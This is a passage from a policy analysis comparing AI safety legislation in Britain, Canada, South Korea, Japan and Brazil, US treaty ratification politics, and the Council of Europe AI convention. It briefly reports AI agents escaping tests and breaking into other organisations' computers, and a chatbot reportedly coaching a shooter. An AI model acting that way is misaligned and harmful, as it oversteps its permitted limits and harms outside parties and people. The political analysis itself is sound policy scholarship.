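The only recent British legislation that touches frontier AI is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which began as an update to security rules for essential services such as energy and transport. In October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers, ministers decided to use the bill to address AI as well. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the Commons, the minister for AI argued that the government couldn't "rely solely on the companies" to judge their own risks (Narayan, 2026). The government then tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, with the details to follow in secondary legislation (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

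Commentators disagree about how much the amendment does. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, who works in the industry, thought the clause too weak. He wrote in the opinion article *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. Smith's and Miller's descriptions could both be accurate if the clause is broadly worded and ministers haven't decided how to use it.

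On 24 November, MPs voted on one amendment to the Lords' changes to the cyber bill. All 86 Conservatives who voted supported it and all 275 Labour MPs who voted opposed it, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). None of the 71 Liberal Democrats voted. The vote is weak evidence of a party split on AI, because the record identifies the amendment only as "Amendment (a) to Lords Amendment 33", and many of the Lords' changes had nothing to do with AI. British parties also vote this way on most amendments, whatever the subject.

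The government has otherwise relied on persuasion. Narayan said in October that "we will legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told ITPro that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). At the end of November Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI and warned of a "dangerous tipping point", but at home he asked companies to be open about their work and offered them the AI Security Institute's help in testing their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

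In Britain, the argument over AI safety is mostly between ministers and Parliament, with Labour members on both sides. A party leader who wanted to make AI safety a Labour or Conservative cause would have trouble deciding which position to take.

### Canada

In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law. The act would have put duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. Critics complained that it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations and that ministers had barely consulted anyone before drafting the bill. The government proposed a definition in 2023.

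The bill was still in a Commons committee when Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament suspended, which caused unfinished government bills to lapse. No party had to vote on a final text, so it's impossible to say whether the act failed because of the opposition or because time ran out. The Liberals had a minority of seats and needed at least one other party's support for every bill, which had already slowed this one down.

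Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as Liberal prime minister and won the April 2025 election, chose not to revive the act, which the previous Liberal government had written. His government's strategy of June 2026, *AI for All*, contains no general AI law. Mondaq's *Canada's National AI Strategy* describes the strategy's main focus as growth, with privacy law, online safety and standards to deal with particular risks.

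Carney's government has kept parts of the old agenda in separate bills. Bill C-36 covers privacy. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly, for example by reducing the risk that a chatbot encourages violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the legislation a good first step but said much depended on the details (Ridder 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*).

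C-34 is closer to child protection than to AI safety policy, though a mass killing has linked the two. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Media reports in September suggested that ChatGPT had coached her. Niki Sharma, the attorney general in British Columbia's left-wing NDP government, asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that prosecutors could hold AI companies accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applied to AI companies, and pointed to C-34 (CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026)). The NDP and the Liberals disagreed about whether preventing another such case required criminal law or a regulator.

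Evan Solomon, the AI minister, promises that the regulator will have "teeth", and the maximum penalty is $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue (BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). But his government has offered little on testing frontier models. When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading international work on AI safety, Solomon cited the chatbot rules and $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's research on safer AI (Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*). Of the two, only the research money addresses severe harm.

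### South Korea

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly overturned it within hours and impeached him on 14 December. It passed the act on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, and impeached the acting president the next day.

Members of both main parties had written AI bills, and a committee merged 19 of them into one text before the crisis began. The act requires labels on some AI-generated content and puts duties on operators of "high-impact" systems. It also requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which is clearly AI safety policy. The act also gives the country's safety institute a basis in law.

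South Korea's 260–1 vote is the strongest piece of evidence from the five countries that opposing parties can agree on binding rules. General goodwill probably doesn't explain it, since the Assembly was removing one leader after another at the time. But South Korean parties usually bargain in committee, and bills that leave committee with both parties' support often pass almost unanimously. The vote is therefore mostly evidence that the parties kept to their bargain during the crisis.

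The largest fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer. Civil society groups criticised the act for exempting defence and national security and for banning no uses of AI, while companies worried about vague duties. Lee Jae-myung, whose Democratic Party had helped write the act while leading the opposition to Yoon, became president in June 2025. His government brought the act into force in January 2026 and gave companies at least a year before it would impose fines.

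### Japan

Japan's AI law requires less of companies than South Korea's. Shigeru Ishiba's coalition cabinet of the Liberal Democratic Party and Komeito submitted the bill in February 2025, and parliament passed it on 28 May. The law set up an AI headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a basic plan. Companies must cooperate with government measures. Officials may investigate misuse and give advice, but the law sets no penalties.

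Ishiba's coalition had lost its majority in the lower house, so it needed votes from other parties. The largest opposition party, the Constitutional Democrats, supported the bill. The Japanese Communist Party opposed it, arguing that it put promoting the technology ahead of protecting people's rights. The Left in the European Parliament also voted against the AI Act, apparently because it thought the act allowed too much.

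A party that wanted strict rules on AI might vote for the Japanese law as a first step or against it as a distraction. Illinois Democrats could have voted either way on their weak 2019 hiring law for the same reasons. Support for the Japanese law is therefore weak evidence of how Japanese parties would divide over compulsory testing. Ishiba resigned later in 2025, and Sanae Takaichi, also a Liberal Democrat, formed a government with a different coalition partner. Her cabinet adopted the first basic plan that December.

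### Brazil

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, based on a draft by a commission of legal experts. It would ban some uses of AI and impose duties on high-risk ones, much like the EU's AI Act. Eduardo Gomes, the senator who steered the bill, belonged to the Liberal Party (PL) of former president Jair Bolsonaro, the main opposition to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Right-wing senators feared censorship, and before the vote the Senate removed social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list. It approved the bill on 10 December 2024 by a symbolic vote, in which the chair declares the result without recording how each senator voted.

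The Chamber of Deputies received Brazil's AI bill in March 2025 and still hadn't voted on it by 5 November 2026, when The Rio Times checked the Chamber's records (*Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). The deputy in charge of the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the centre-right Progressistas, hadn't filed his opinion. In June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had postponed the vote until he could reach an understanding with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). He wanted one because any change by the Chamber sends the bill back to the Senate. A month later legislators postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

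Much of the remaining dispute has little to do with safety. The Senate's text would make AI developers publish a summary of the copyrighted material they use and pay its owners, which sets publishers and artists against technology companies. A rival proposal, Bill 762/2026, would concentrate on sectors where a mistake can lead to the loss of lives, rights or essential services. The opinion article *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO* (Diniz and Redondo, 2026) presents the choice as one between a general framework and a narrower law. The Chamber's page lists about 40 bills attached to Bill 2338.

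The Chamber acted much faster on a government bill about competition in digital markets. On 3 December 2026 it voted 311–160, with 2 abstentions, to let the competition authority put special obligations on the largest platforms, as *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026) reports. The PL and Novo, a free-market party, had asked for a delay. Bia Kicis, a PL deputy, warned that the bill could affect search and recommendation systems and drive companies away. Much of the opposition still objected after the deputy in charge of the bill raised the number of criteria a platform must meet from four to six, and although he had the backing of Brazil's main industry confederation and its banking federation.

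The AI bill came from the Senate's president and was handled by an opposition senator, while the other bill came from Lula's government and was attacked by opposition parties. This is roughly what one would expect if parties take their cues from a bill's sponsor. However, the bills concern different subjects, and the opposition might have divided the Senate over the AI bill too if anyone had requested a recorded vote. Right-wing deputies could still contest it in the Chamber.

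### Explaining the differences

Five cases can rule out a few simple explanations, but they can't settle the choice among those that remain.

In South Korea, two parties held more than nine-tenths of the Assembly's seats and were in open conflict, yet they agreed on the strongest AI law that any of the five countries has passed. This doesn't fit the pattern that a comparison of the United States with the European Parliament might suggest, in which two-party systems divide over AI while coalition politics brings parties together. Brazil has far more parties in Congress, and they split over digital markets.

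Governments that can't pass laws alone tend to look for agreement with other parties, but they don't always reach it. Yoon's party in South Korea and Ishiba's coalition in Japan both lacked a majority, and both countries passed AI laws with opposition support. Trudeau's party in Canada also lacked a majority, but his bill died in committee. In Brazil, Lula's allies also depend on other parties in Congress. Burnham's party in Britain has enough seats to act alone but hasn't, which suggests that the opposition isn't the obstacle there.

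Another possible explanation is whether a country has frontier developers to protect. In the United States, AI companies and investors finance campaigns in both parties. France and Germany tried to soften the AI Act while Mistral and Aleph Alpha were trying to compete. But the five countries differ too little in this respect to test the explanation. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Canada and South Korea have ambitious AI companies that trail the leaders. The British business committee notes that the most advanced models come mostly from American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's legal reach.

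None of the five countries has a frontier developer with both the money and the motive to make AI a party issue at home. Even so, parties can disagree about regulating foreign companies. In Brazil, the right opposed a digital markets bill whose obvious targets are American companies, even though large parts of Brazilian business supported it.

The content of the laws fits the pattern better. Japan's law has no penalties and South Korea's has tiny ones, and both passed. Canada's act would have allowed fines of up to 5% of global revenue for the worst offences, and Brazil's bill allows up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) for each violation. Neither has become law. This is consistent with the view that agreement ends when rules impose costs, but both stalled bills had other problems. The Canadian one lapsed when a prime minister resigned, and copyright disputes complicated the Brazilian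 one. With only four cases, the evidence for an effect of penalties would look much weaker if the Brazilian Chamber passed the Senate's text next year with votes from the PL.

Pressure from Washington could also have discouraged binding laws after Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. The timing is consistent with this, since South Korea's Assembly and Brazil's Senate approved their texts in December 2024 and none of the five countries has since enacted duties aimed at frontier developers. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it, so its ministers had reason to expect retaliation if they regulated American AI companies. But the Canadian act lapsed two weeks before Trump took office, and Britain's Labour government had already gone six months without publishing a bill.

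American influence is more direct in the case of the British institute. The Trump administration for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining American frontier models. Narayan announced in October 2026 that the institute had resumed testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A minister who depends on American goodwill for access may hesitate to legislate against American companies. But the block could also persuade Parliament to make access a legal duty, as the business committee now wants.

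American pressure doesn't explain every country's policy, and Brazil is the clearest counterexample. In 2025 Trump put heavy tariffs on Brazilian goods and complained, among other things, about how Brazil treated American social media companies. The Chamber still passed the digital markets bill, which Lula's government had written, the following year.

In these countries, the most consistent change is that parties become less enthusiastic about binding rules once they have to govern. Labour promised a law in opposition and hasn't produced one. South Korea's Democratic Party helped to write one and then held back the fines. Canada's Liberals don't fit this pattern, because they proposed their act after nearly seven years in office and abandoned it while still in power. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties speak more favourably of AI than opposition parties do, which would predict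 the British and South Korean cases. Another possible explanation is that AI became more valuable to every government's growth plans between 2022 and 2026, in which case Labour and the Liberals would have softened their positions whoever was in power.

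## Arguments over whether agreement at home survives a treaty negotiation

Labour in Britain and the Democratic Party in South Korea both grew more cautious about binding rules once they took office. An AI treaty would be harder for a governing party than a domestic law, because the party would have to satisfy foreign governments as well as its own legislature. People disagree about whether cross-party support would survive the negotiations.

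Some think agreement at home carries over into negotiations, because foreign governments trust a promise more when both parties back it. China has little reason to restrain its AI companies in exchange for American limits that the next president may abandon. Ronald Reagan made a similar point about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), he said the Senate's unanimous approval had shown the world that the United States was willing to act.

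Others expect the parties to split over a treaty even if they agree on AI safety at home. The executive usually negotiates alone, and legislators who would vote for a testing law may not have agreed to let foreign inspectors into American companies. Trust in international bodies also differs by party. Democratic state legislators gave the United Nations and the EU more weight than Republican ones did in 2022, and Democratic voters are much more likely than Republicans to trust the EU to regulate AI.

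The remaining position is that party matters little, because whoever governs will defend the national interest. On this view, countries with leading AI companies will resist limits on them, and other countries will favour such limits. The talks on the EU's AI Act offer some support. In November 2023 a centrist government in France, a centre-left one in Germany and a right-wing one in Italy all asked for softer rules on general-purpose models.

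### Putnam's two-level game

The standard account of how domestic politics affects negotiations is Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Putnam argued against treating a country as a single player with one interest, because leaders within one government usually disagree about what the national interest requires. He called an extreme version of that approach "a unitary-actor model run amok".

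His main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised to spend more to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the American president, Jimmy Carter, to stop holding down domestic oil prices. Each policy already had supporters inside the government that promised it, but they were losing the argument at home until foreign pressure helped them win. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public while privately favouring the spending.

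Putnam pictures each leader as playing at two tables. Negotiators work out a tentative agreement at the international table, and legislators, agencies and interest groups then accept or reject it at the domestic table. They can't amend it, because any change would have to be renegotiated with the other country. Putnam calls this step ratification even when nobody formally votes, since a group can also sink a deal by withholding cooperation the government needs.

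A country's "win-set" is the range of agreements that would win approval at home. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so wider win-sets make a deal more likely.

Suppose two countries are negotiating how many days before release a developer must give inspectors a new model. The first country's legislature would accept up to 60 days and the second's would insist on at least 30, so they can settle anywhere from 30 to 60. If the first legislature then refuses more than 40, the range shrinks to 30 to 40, all of it close to what that legislature wanted. If it refuses more than 20, no deal is possible.

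A narrow range therefore helps a negotiator until it makes agreement impossible. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The warning was true and gave him a reason to refuse concessions. The Senate approved the two treaties 68–32, one vote more than each needed.

A narrow range also makes promises less credible. Putnam distinguishes deliberately breaking a promise from what he calls involuntary defection, when a government can't get its legislature to agree. The other side suffers the same loss in both cases. If China's negotiators doubted that the Senate would approve a deal, they would have reason to hold back even if they trusted the president completely.

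Putnam's theory supports the credibility argument, but it doesn't say that more agreement at home is always better, because a divided country can be easier to bargain with. If 45% of a legislature would accept only a treaty on testing, another 45% only a treaty limiting the size of models, and the last 10% either one, each treaty would get 55% of the vote and the negotiator could offer either. If 90% would accept only the testing treaty and the other 10% either one, everyone would vote for testing, but the negotiator would have nothing else to offer.

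This advantage exists only where a simple majority can approve a treaty. Where approval takes two-thirds, as in the United States, 55% support would not be enough for either treaty, and the negotiator would do better with a legislature that agreed on one of them.

Putnam argued that the win-set is also smaller when people lose little if talks fail, and he thought most Americans were in that position because their country depends less on others than small, open economies do. That fits the national interest argument, since countries without frontier developers have more to gain from a treaty that covers those developers. He also argued that public controversy often brings in people who care less about whether talks fail, as he thought happened over the Panama Canal. If AI becomes a party issue, the range of treaties the Senate would accept will therefore probably shrink, even if no senator's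 opinion of the danger changes.

### The American two-thirds rule

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Democrats will have a 56–44 majority from January 2027, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so at least 11 Republicans, a quarter of the total, would have to join every Democrat. Each Democrat who votes no means one more Republican is needed, while absences lower the threshold slightly.

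The four Republican senators who defeated the ban on state AI laws in 2025 would be seven short of the number needed to approve a treaty. Either party could block a treaty alone, since that takes only 34 senators.

Only the president can submit a treaty to the Senate, and Donald Trump holds that office until January 2029. Any AI treaty that comes to a vote before then will be one he has chosen to negotiate, which would make Republican votes much easier to win. Democrats would have to decide whether to give him a diplomatic success.

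Few countries make treaties so hard to ratify. In Britain, the government can ratify a treaty unless the House of Commons votes to delay it, so a prime minister with a majority can promise more than an American president can. For the same reason, a British negotiator would struggle to claim that Parliament would never accept a proposal.

### How earlier treaties fared

The Senate's votes on arms control and on the ozone layer offer a rough guide to which agreements carry over.

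| Treaty | Vote | President | For–against | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | March 1988 | Reagan (Republican) | 83–0 | All who voted |
| INF Treaty, banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | May 1988 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | All but 4 who voted |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, on nuclear tests | October 1999 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 4 |
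| New START, limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons | December 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 13 of 39 who voted |
| Kigali Amendment, on refrigerants that warm the climate | September 2022 | Biden (Democrat) | 69–27 | At least 19 |

Reagan's two treaties passed almost without opposition. The Senate debated the Montreal Protocol for two minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. Only one Democrat voted against the INF Treaty, according to the same paper's *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*.

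The ozone case is the best evidence for the national interest argument, because Reagan backed the treaty even though he disliked regulation and his more conservative advisers opposed it. The National Security Archive (2024), which published declassified documents on the decision, credits a White House analysis that found doing nothing would cost far more than banning the chemicals. But Reagan's advisers had argued over what the national interest was, as Putnam would expect, and a different president might have settled the argument differently.

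Democratic presidents have had more trouble getting arms treaties ratified. New START was the first arms deal with Russia negotiated by a Democratic administration to win Senate approval, according to The Washington Times (2010). One common explanation is that voters and senators trust a hawkish president not to give too much away, as when Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, went to China. *The Ratification Premium*, an article on arms control in the journal *World Politics*, argues that dovish presidents can get around this problem, for example by making deals with other politicians.

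Obama made such a deal over New START. Few people had expected the treaty to be controversial, since military leaders and nearly every former Republican secretary of state or defence supported it, as Brookings noted at the time. Then Republicans gained six Senate seats in November 2010. Jon Kyl, the Republican bargaining over the treaty, said he didn't think the Senate could finish it that year. A Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that the election meant Obama would have to offer more to get the treaty approved. The administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons programme, and the Senate voted before the new members arrived. Thirteen Republicans joined 58 Democrats and allied independents in voting for the treaty, as ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* shows. If every senator voted, Obama needed nine Republicans in the old Senate and would have needed 14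 in the new one.

The test-ban treaty is the clearest case of agreement at home that didn't carry over to a treaty. The United States had already stopped testing nuclear weapons, and Republicans who voted against the treaty said they supported its aims and wanted the pause in testing to continue, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). They thought the treaty was flawed. USIS's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reports that party leaders tried and failed to postpone the vote, probably until 2001. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* attributes the defeat to bad tactics on all sides. Democrats had demanded action without having the votes to approve the treaty, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, called their bluff by scheduling a vote.

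Better tactics might have saved the treaty for a later Senate, but they wouldn't have won 19 more votes that week. Senators who were happy for their country not to test weren't willing to promise that it never would, particularly if they doubted that other countries would keep the same promise.

Domestic law came before both ozone votes. The United States had banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978, and in 2020 Congress ordered companies to phase down the refrigerants that the Kigali Amendment covers. By the time senators voted on each treaty, much of it required other countries to do what American companies were already doing. A treaty on shared testing standards for frontier models could work the same way if Congress had already passed a testing law. A treaty that limited how capable models could become would be more like the nuclear test ban, since a country that cheated could gain a military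 advantage.

Cross-party agreement can also work against a treaty. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed a climate treaty on Kyoto's terms. Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year anyway, but he never submitted it to the Senate. Presidents rarely submit treaties that they expect the Senate to reject, so the table overstates the Senate's willingness to approve treaties.

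### Agreements that bypass the Senate

Presidents often avoid the need for a two-thirds Senate vote by concluding an executive agreement, which still binds the country internationally, or by endorsing a political declaration, which is not legally binding. Either lets a president cooperate abroad without support from the other party, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement on his own authority in 2016. Trump took it out, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump took it out again.

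The three US reversals on the Paris Agreement are hard to reconcile with the view that national interest outweighs party, since the country's interests changed much less than its leadership did. Such a record would also make a foreign government want a treaty rather than an executive agreement.

However, a treaty gives less protection than the two-thirds rule suggests. The Senate approved the INF Treaty 93–5, but Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without a Senate vote, after American officials from both parties had accused Russia for years of violating it. Treaties last partly because leaving one is embarrassing and damaging, and more so when both parties support it.

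Congress can also approve an international agreement by ordinary legislation, which needs only a majority in each chamber, though senators can filibuster it unless a special rule prevents them. Congress has often approved trade agreements this way. According to Putnam, it promised an up-or-down vote on them in 1974, after its refusal to carry out part of an earlier deal had made foreign governments wary. An AI agreement on the same terms would need far fewer Republican votes than a treaty, and it would create an American law that the next president couldn't repeal alone. But Congress would first have to pass the special rule, and the president would have to sign it.

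### What voters think of an AI agreement

American voters agree much more about the aim of AI policy than about working with other countries. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, a gap of 6 points. On whether to coordinate with other countries or act alone, the parties were about 20 points apart, and voters as a whole split 51% to 49%. This is the most direct evidence that agreement on domestic policy doesn't extend to international cooperation, because the same people answered both questions.

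China is probably a large part of the reason. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, most people in both parties said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the same about competing with countries like China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, October 2026). In a September Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). Even so, they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind, and many, especially Trump's voters, put a priority on keeping a lead.

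Few Americans in either party think the United States leads China in AI. In June, 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was more advanced, while 30% and 43% said China was. Democrats were more worried about the race on this measure, yet they are more willing to cooperate. So the parties seem to disagree less about who is winning than about whether other countries can be trusted.

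Republican voters support some international agreements. In a University of Maryland survey, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported a treaty, enforced by an international agency, to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Overall support was 74%, down from 81% in 2024. Respondents first heard arguments on both sides, including that a country that held back could give its enemies an advantage. Weapons aren't the same as commercial AI models, and few people had probably thought about the question before, but the result is very different from that of the Fox News poll.

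The wording may explain the contrast. "Coordinating with other countries" could mean accepting restraints that China ignores, while a ban with an enforcement agency is at least meant to restrain everyone. An earlier poll reported by TIME also found voters in both parties sceptical that the United States should race ahead without rules to beat China.

If Republicans object mainly to being the only side that slows down, a treaty could win votes that a domestic law can't. Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium for fear of China. Congress has no power to slow down Chinese companies, but a negotiator might be able to offer a Chinese slowdown as part of a treaty. Putnam calls this kind of bargain "synergistic linkage". It gives legislators an option they couldn't have created themselves, without changing what anyone wants. At Bonn, foreign promises of faster growth helped Carter's advisers win the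 argument over oil prices in the same way.

Agreement at home is weakest on enforcement. Inspectors can count missiles, but checking what a company is training in a data centre is much harder. Senators who doubted that anyone could detect a secret nuclear test would have stronger grounds to doubt that an AI treaty could be verified. Many Republicans might accept a treaty if they believed China would obey it, and reject the same text if they thought China would cheat. Pollsters can tell respondents that an agency will enforce the ban, but a president would have to persuade 67 senators that it would.

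## Party politics in the Council of Europe convention and the autonomous weapons talks

No president has yet had to persuade the Senate to approve an AI treaty, but governments have come close to writing one in two negotiations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024. In Geneva, diplomats have argued for more than a decade about weapons that pick their own targets. Several of the countries involved changed governing party during the negotiations, so their positions before and after can be compared.

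The Council of Europe convention covers whether governments, and to a lesser extent companies, respect people's rights when they use AI. The autonomous weapons talks cover machines that attack on their own after a soldier has switched them on. Both can show whether a new government keeps a position on AI that its opponents took. Neither deals with loss of control over advanced AI or with a treaty to inspect or limit frontier models, so they can't show which parties would accept such a treaty.

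### What the convention requires

A state that ratifies the convention must make sure its public authorities and companies acting for them use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Rotenberg (2025), who took part in the drafting as an expert, published the text with a commentary in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention requires governments to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to give them a way to seek a remedy if it violates their rights. Governments must also assess risks, consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights, and set up independent oversight. A conference of the member states would review how well they comply.

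Each state decides how to meet these duties, in proportion to how likely and severe the harm is. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the talks from interviews with participants. She notes that the convention applies existing rights to AI and creates no new ones.

The convention does not cover national defence and lets states exempt national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This leaves out most of the period in which AI safety policy would have frontier developers test their models. The exception for testing arguably covers an AI agent that escapes a test and breaks into other people's computers, since that invades their privacy. But the drafters probably did not have such cases in mind,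 because they finished the text in March 2024, more than two years before the incidents of that kind that alarmed Congress.

### The dispute over private companies

Negotiators fought hardest over whether the convention should cover private companies. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU's members, wanted to cover companies by default and let states opt out. The United States wanted to exempt companies unless a state opted in. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position. By early 2024 the talks had reached a stalemate, and those four governments and Israel were threatening not to sign if the treaty applied to companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*.

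These negotiators worked for Joe Biden, who wanted more AI regulation at home, but their position might have seemed Republican to someone who knew only American party politics. Hoxtell explains it by the limits of Biden's power. Congress hadn't passed a general AI law, and Biden's own executive order applied largely to federal agencies. His negotiators could offer binding rules on government use because the administration already had authority over that, and they told the others that Washington could sign only if there was an opt-in. This argument succeeded, which fits Putnam's claim that negotiators can gain bargaining power when only a narrow range of agreements is acceptable at home.

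The Software & Information Industry Association and two other industry groups wrote to Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, urging him not to support binding requirements for companies. They objected to surrendering authority to "an unelected European body". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which Rotenberg runs, had written to urge the opposite. The administration's position had been the same from the beginning, so the industry letter probably didn't create it.

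The governments on the American side had little else in common politically. Canada's were Liberals, Britain's were Conservatives and Japan's were Liberal Democrats, a conservative party despite the name. Canada's Liberals were trying at the same time to pass a domestic law that would have put duties on companies, so they evidently didn't think that wanting a rule at home committed them to accepting it in a treaty. Left-wing and right-wing governments in the EU accepted a common position, partly because their companies would have to obey the AI Act anyway.

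The compromise is in Article 3. Every party to the convention must "address risks and impacts" from private companies' use of AI, and must declare how it will do so. It can apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act.

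Experts on the treaty describe its treatment of companies differently. Hoxtell writes that it exempts most private sector activity, while Rotenberg writes that it covers companies and offers two ways to comply. Rotenberg is right about the wording, since no state may ignore private sector activity. Hoxtell's description is closer to what an unwilling government could get away with, because almost anything could count as an appropriate measure.

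The two sides swapped positions on national security. Biden's officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly to make it hard for governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, to join. EU governments insisted on an exemption, as they had in the AI Act, and the Americans gave way. Party explains this dispute no better than the other one. Each side resisted international rules that its own law gave it no mandate to accept.

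### Who signed, and what happened when governments changed

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* names ten signatories that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's treaty record, confirms the list. (Counts of 37 signatories, which circulated a few months later, include each of the EU's 27 members separately.)

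By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, ten of which had signed after Donald Trump returned to office. These ten included Canada and Japan, which both signed on 11 February 2025. Canada had no general AI law when it signed, because its own AI bill had lapsed five weeks earlier.

Only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe convention, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU isn't a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. The convention was still not in force in October.

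In the United Kingdom, Conservatives negotiated the convention and Labour signed it, two months after winning the 2024 election. The Conservatives would probably have signed it too. They had objected to covering companies by default, but negotiators changed the text to meet that objection in March 2024, while the Conservatives were still in power. That change explains the signature better than the election does, although Labour had promised binding rules on frontier developers. Labour has not yet ratified the convention, which suggests that it doesn't care much more about it than the Conservatives did.

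Trump has taken no publicly recorded action directly on the convention, and the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) still lists the United States as a signatory. But he rescinded the Biden executive order that had shaped the American negotiating position. In January 2026, after a review that also covered treaties, he ordered his government to leave 66 international organisations (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026)). One was the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, according to Kyiv Independent's *Trump pulls US from 66 'wasteful' international organizations, targeting Venice Commission, UN* (2026).

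A president can formally disown a treaty signature, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court and Trump did in 2019 with the Arms Trade Treaty. An unratified signature commits the United States to very little, so Trump may have left the AI convention alone because disowning it isn't worth the trouble. Hoxtell thinks ratification under Trump is highly unlikely.

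The change of party in the White House doesn't fully explain why the United States hasn't ratified the convention. Nineteen other governments haven't ratified it either, and they range from social democrats in Norway to conservatives in Japan. Hoxtell writes that governments in general have become more interested in competitiveness and national security than in binding rules since the talks began. Some of the American inaction would probably have happened under a Democratic president, who would also have needed the votes of 67 senators or had to claim the power to join without them. The 2024 election most clearly affected the domestic policy underlying the treaty. Biden's State Department had presented the convention as consistent with rules that federal agencies already followed, and several of those rules came from orders that a successor could cancel.

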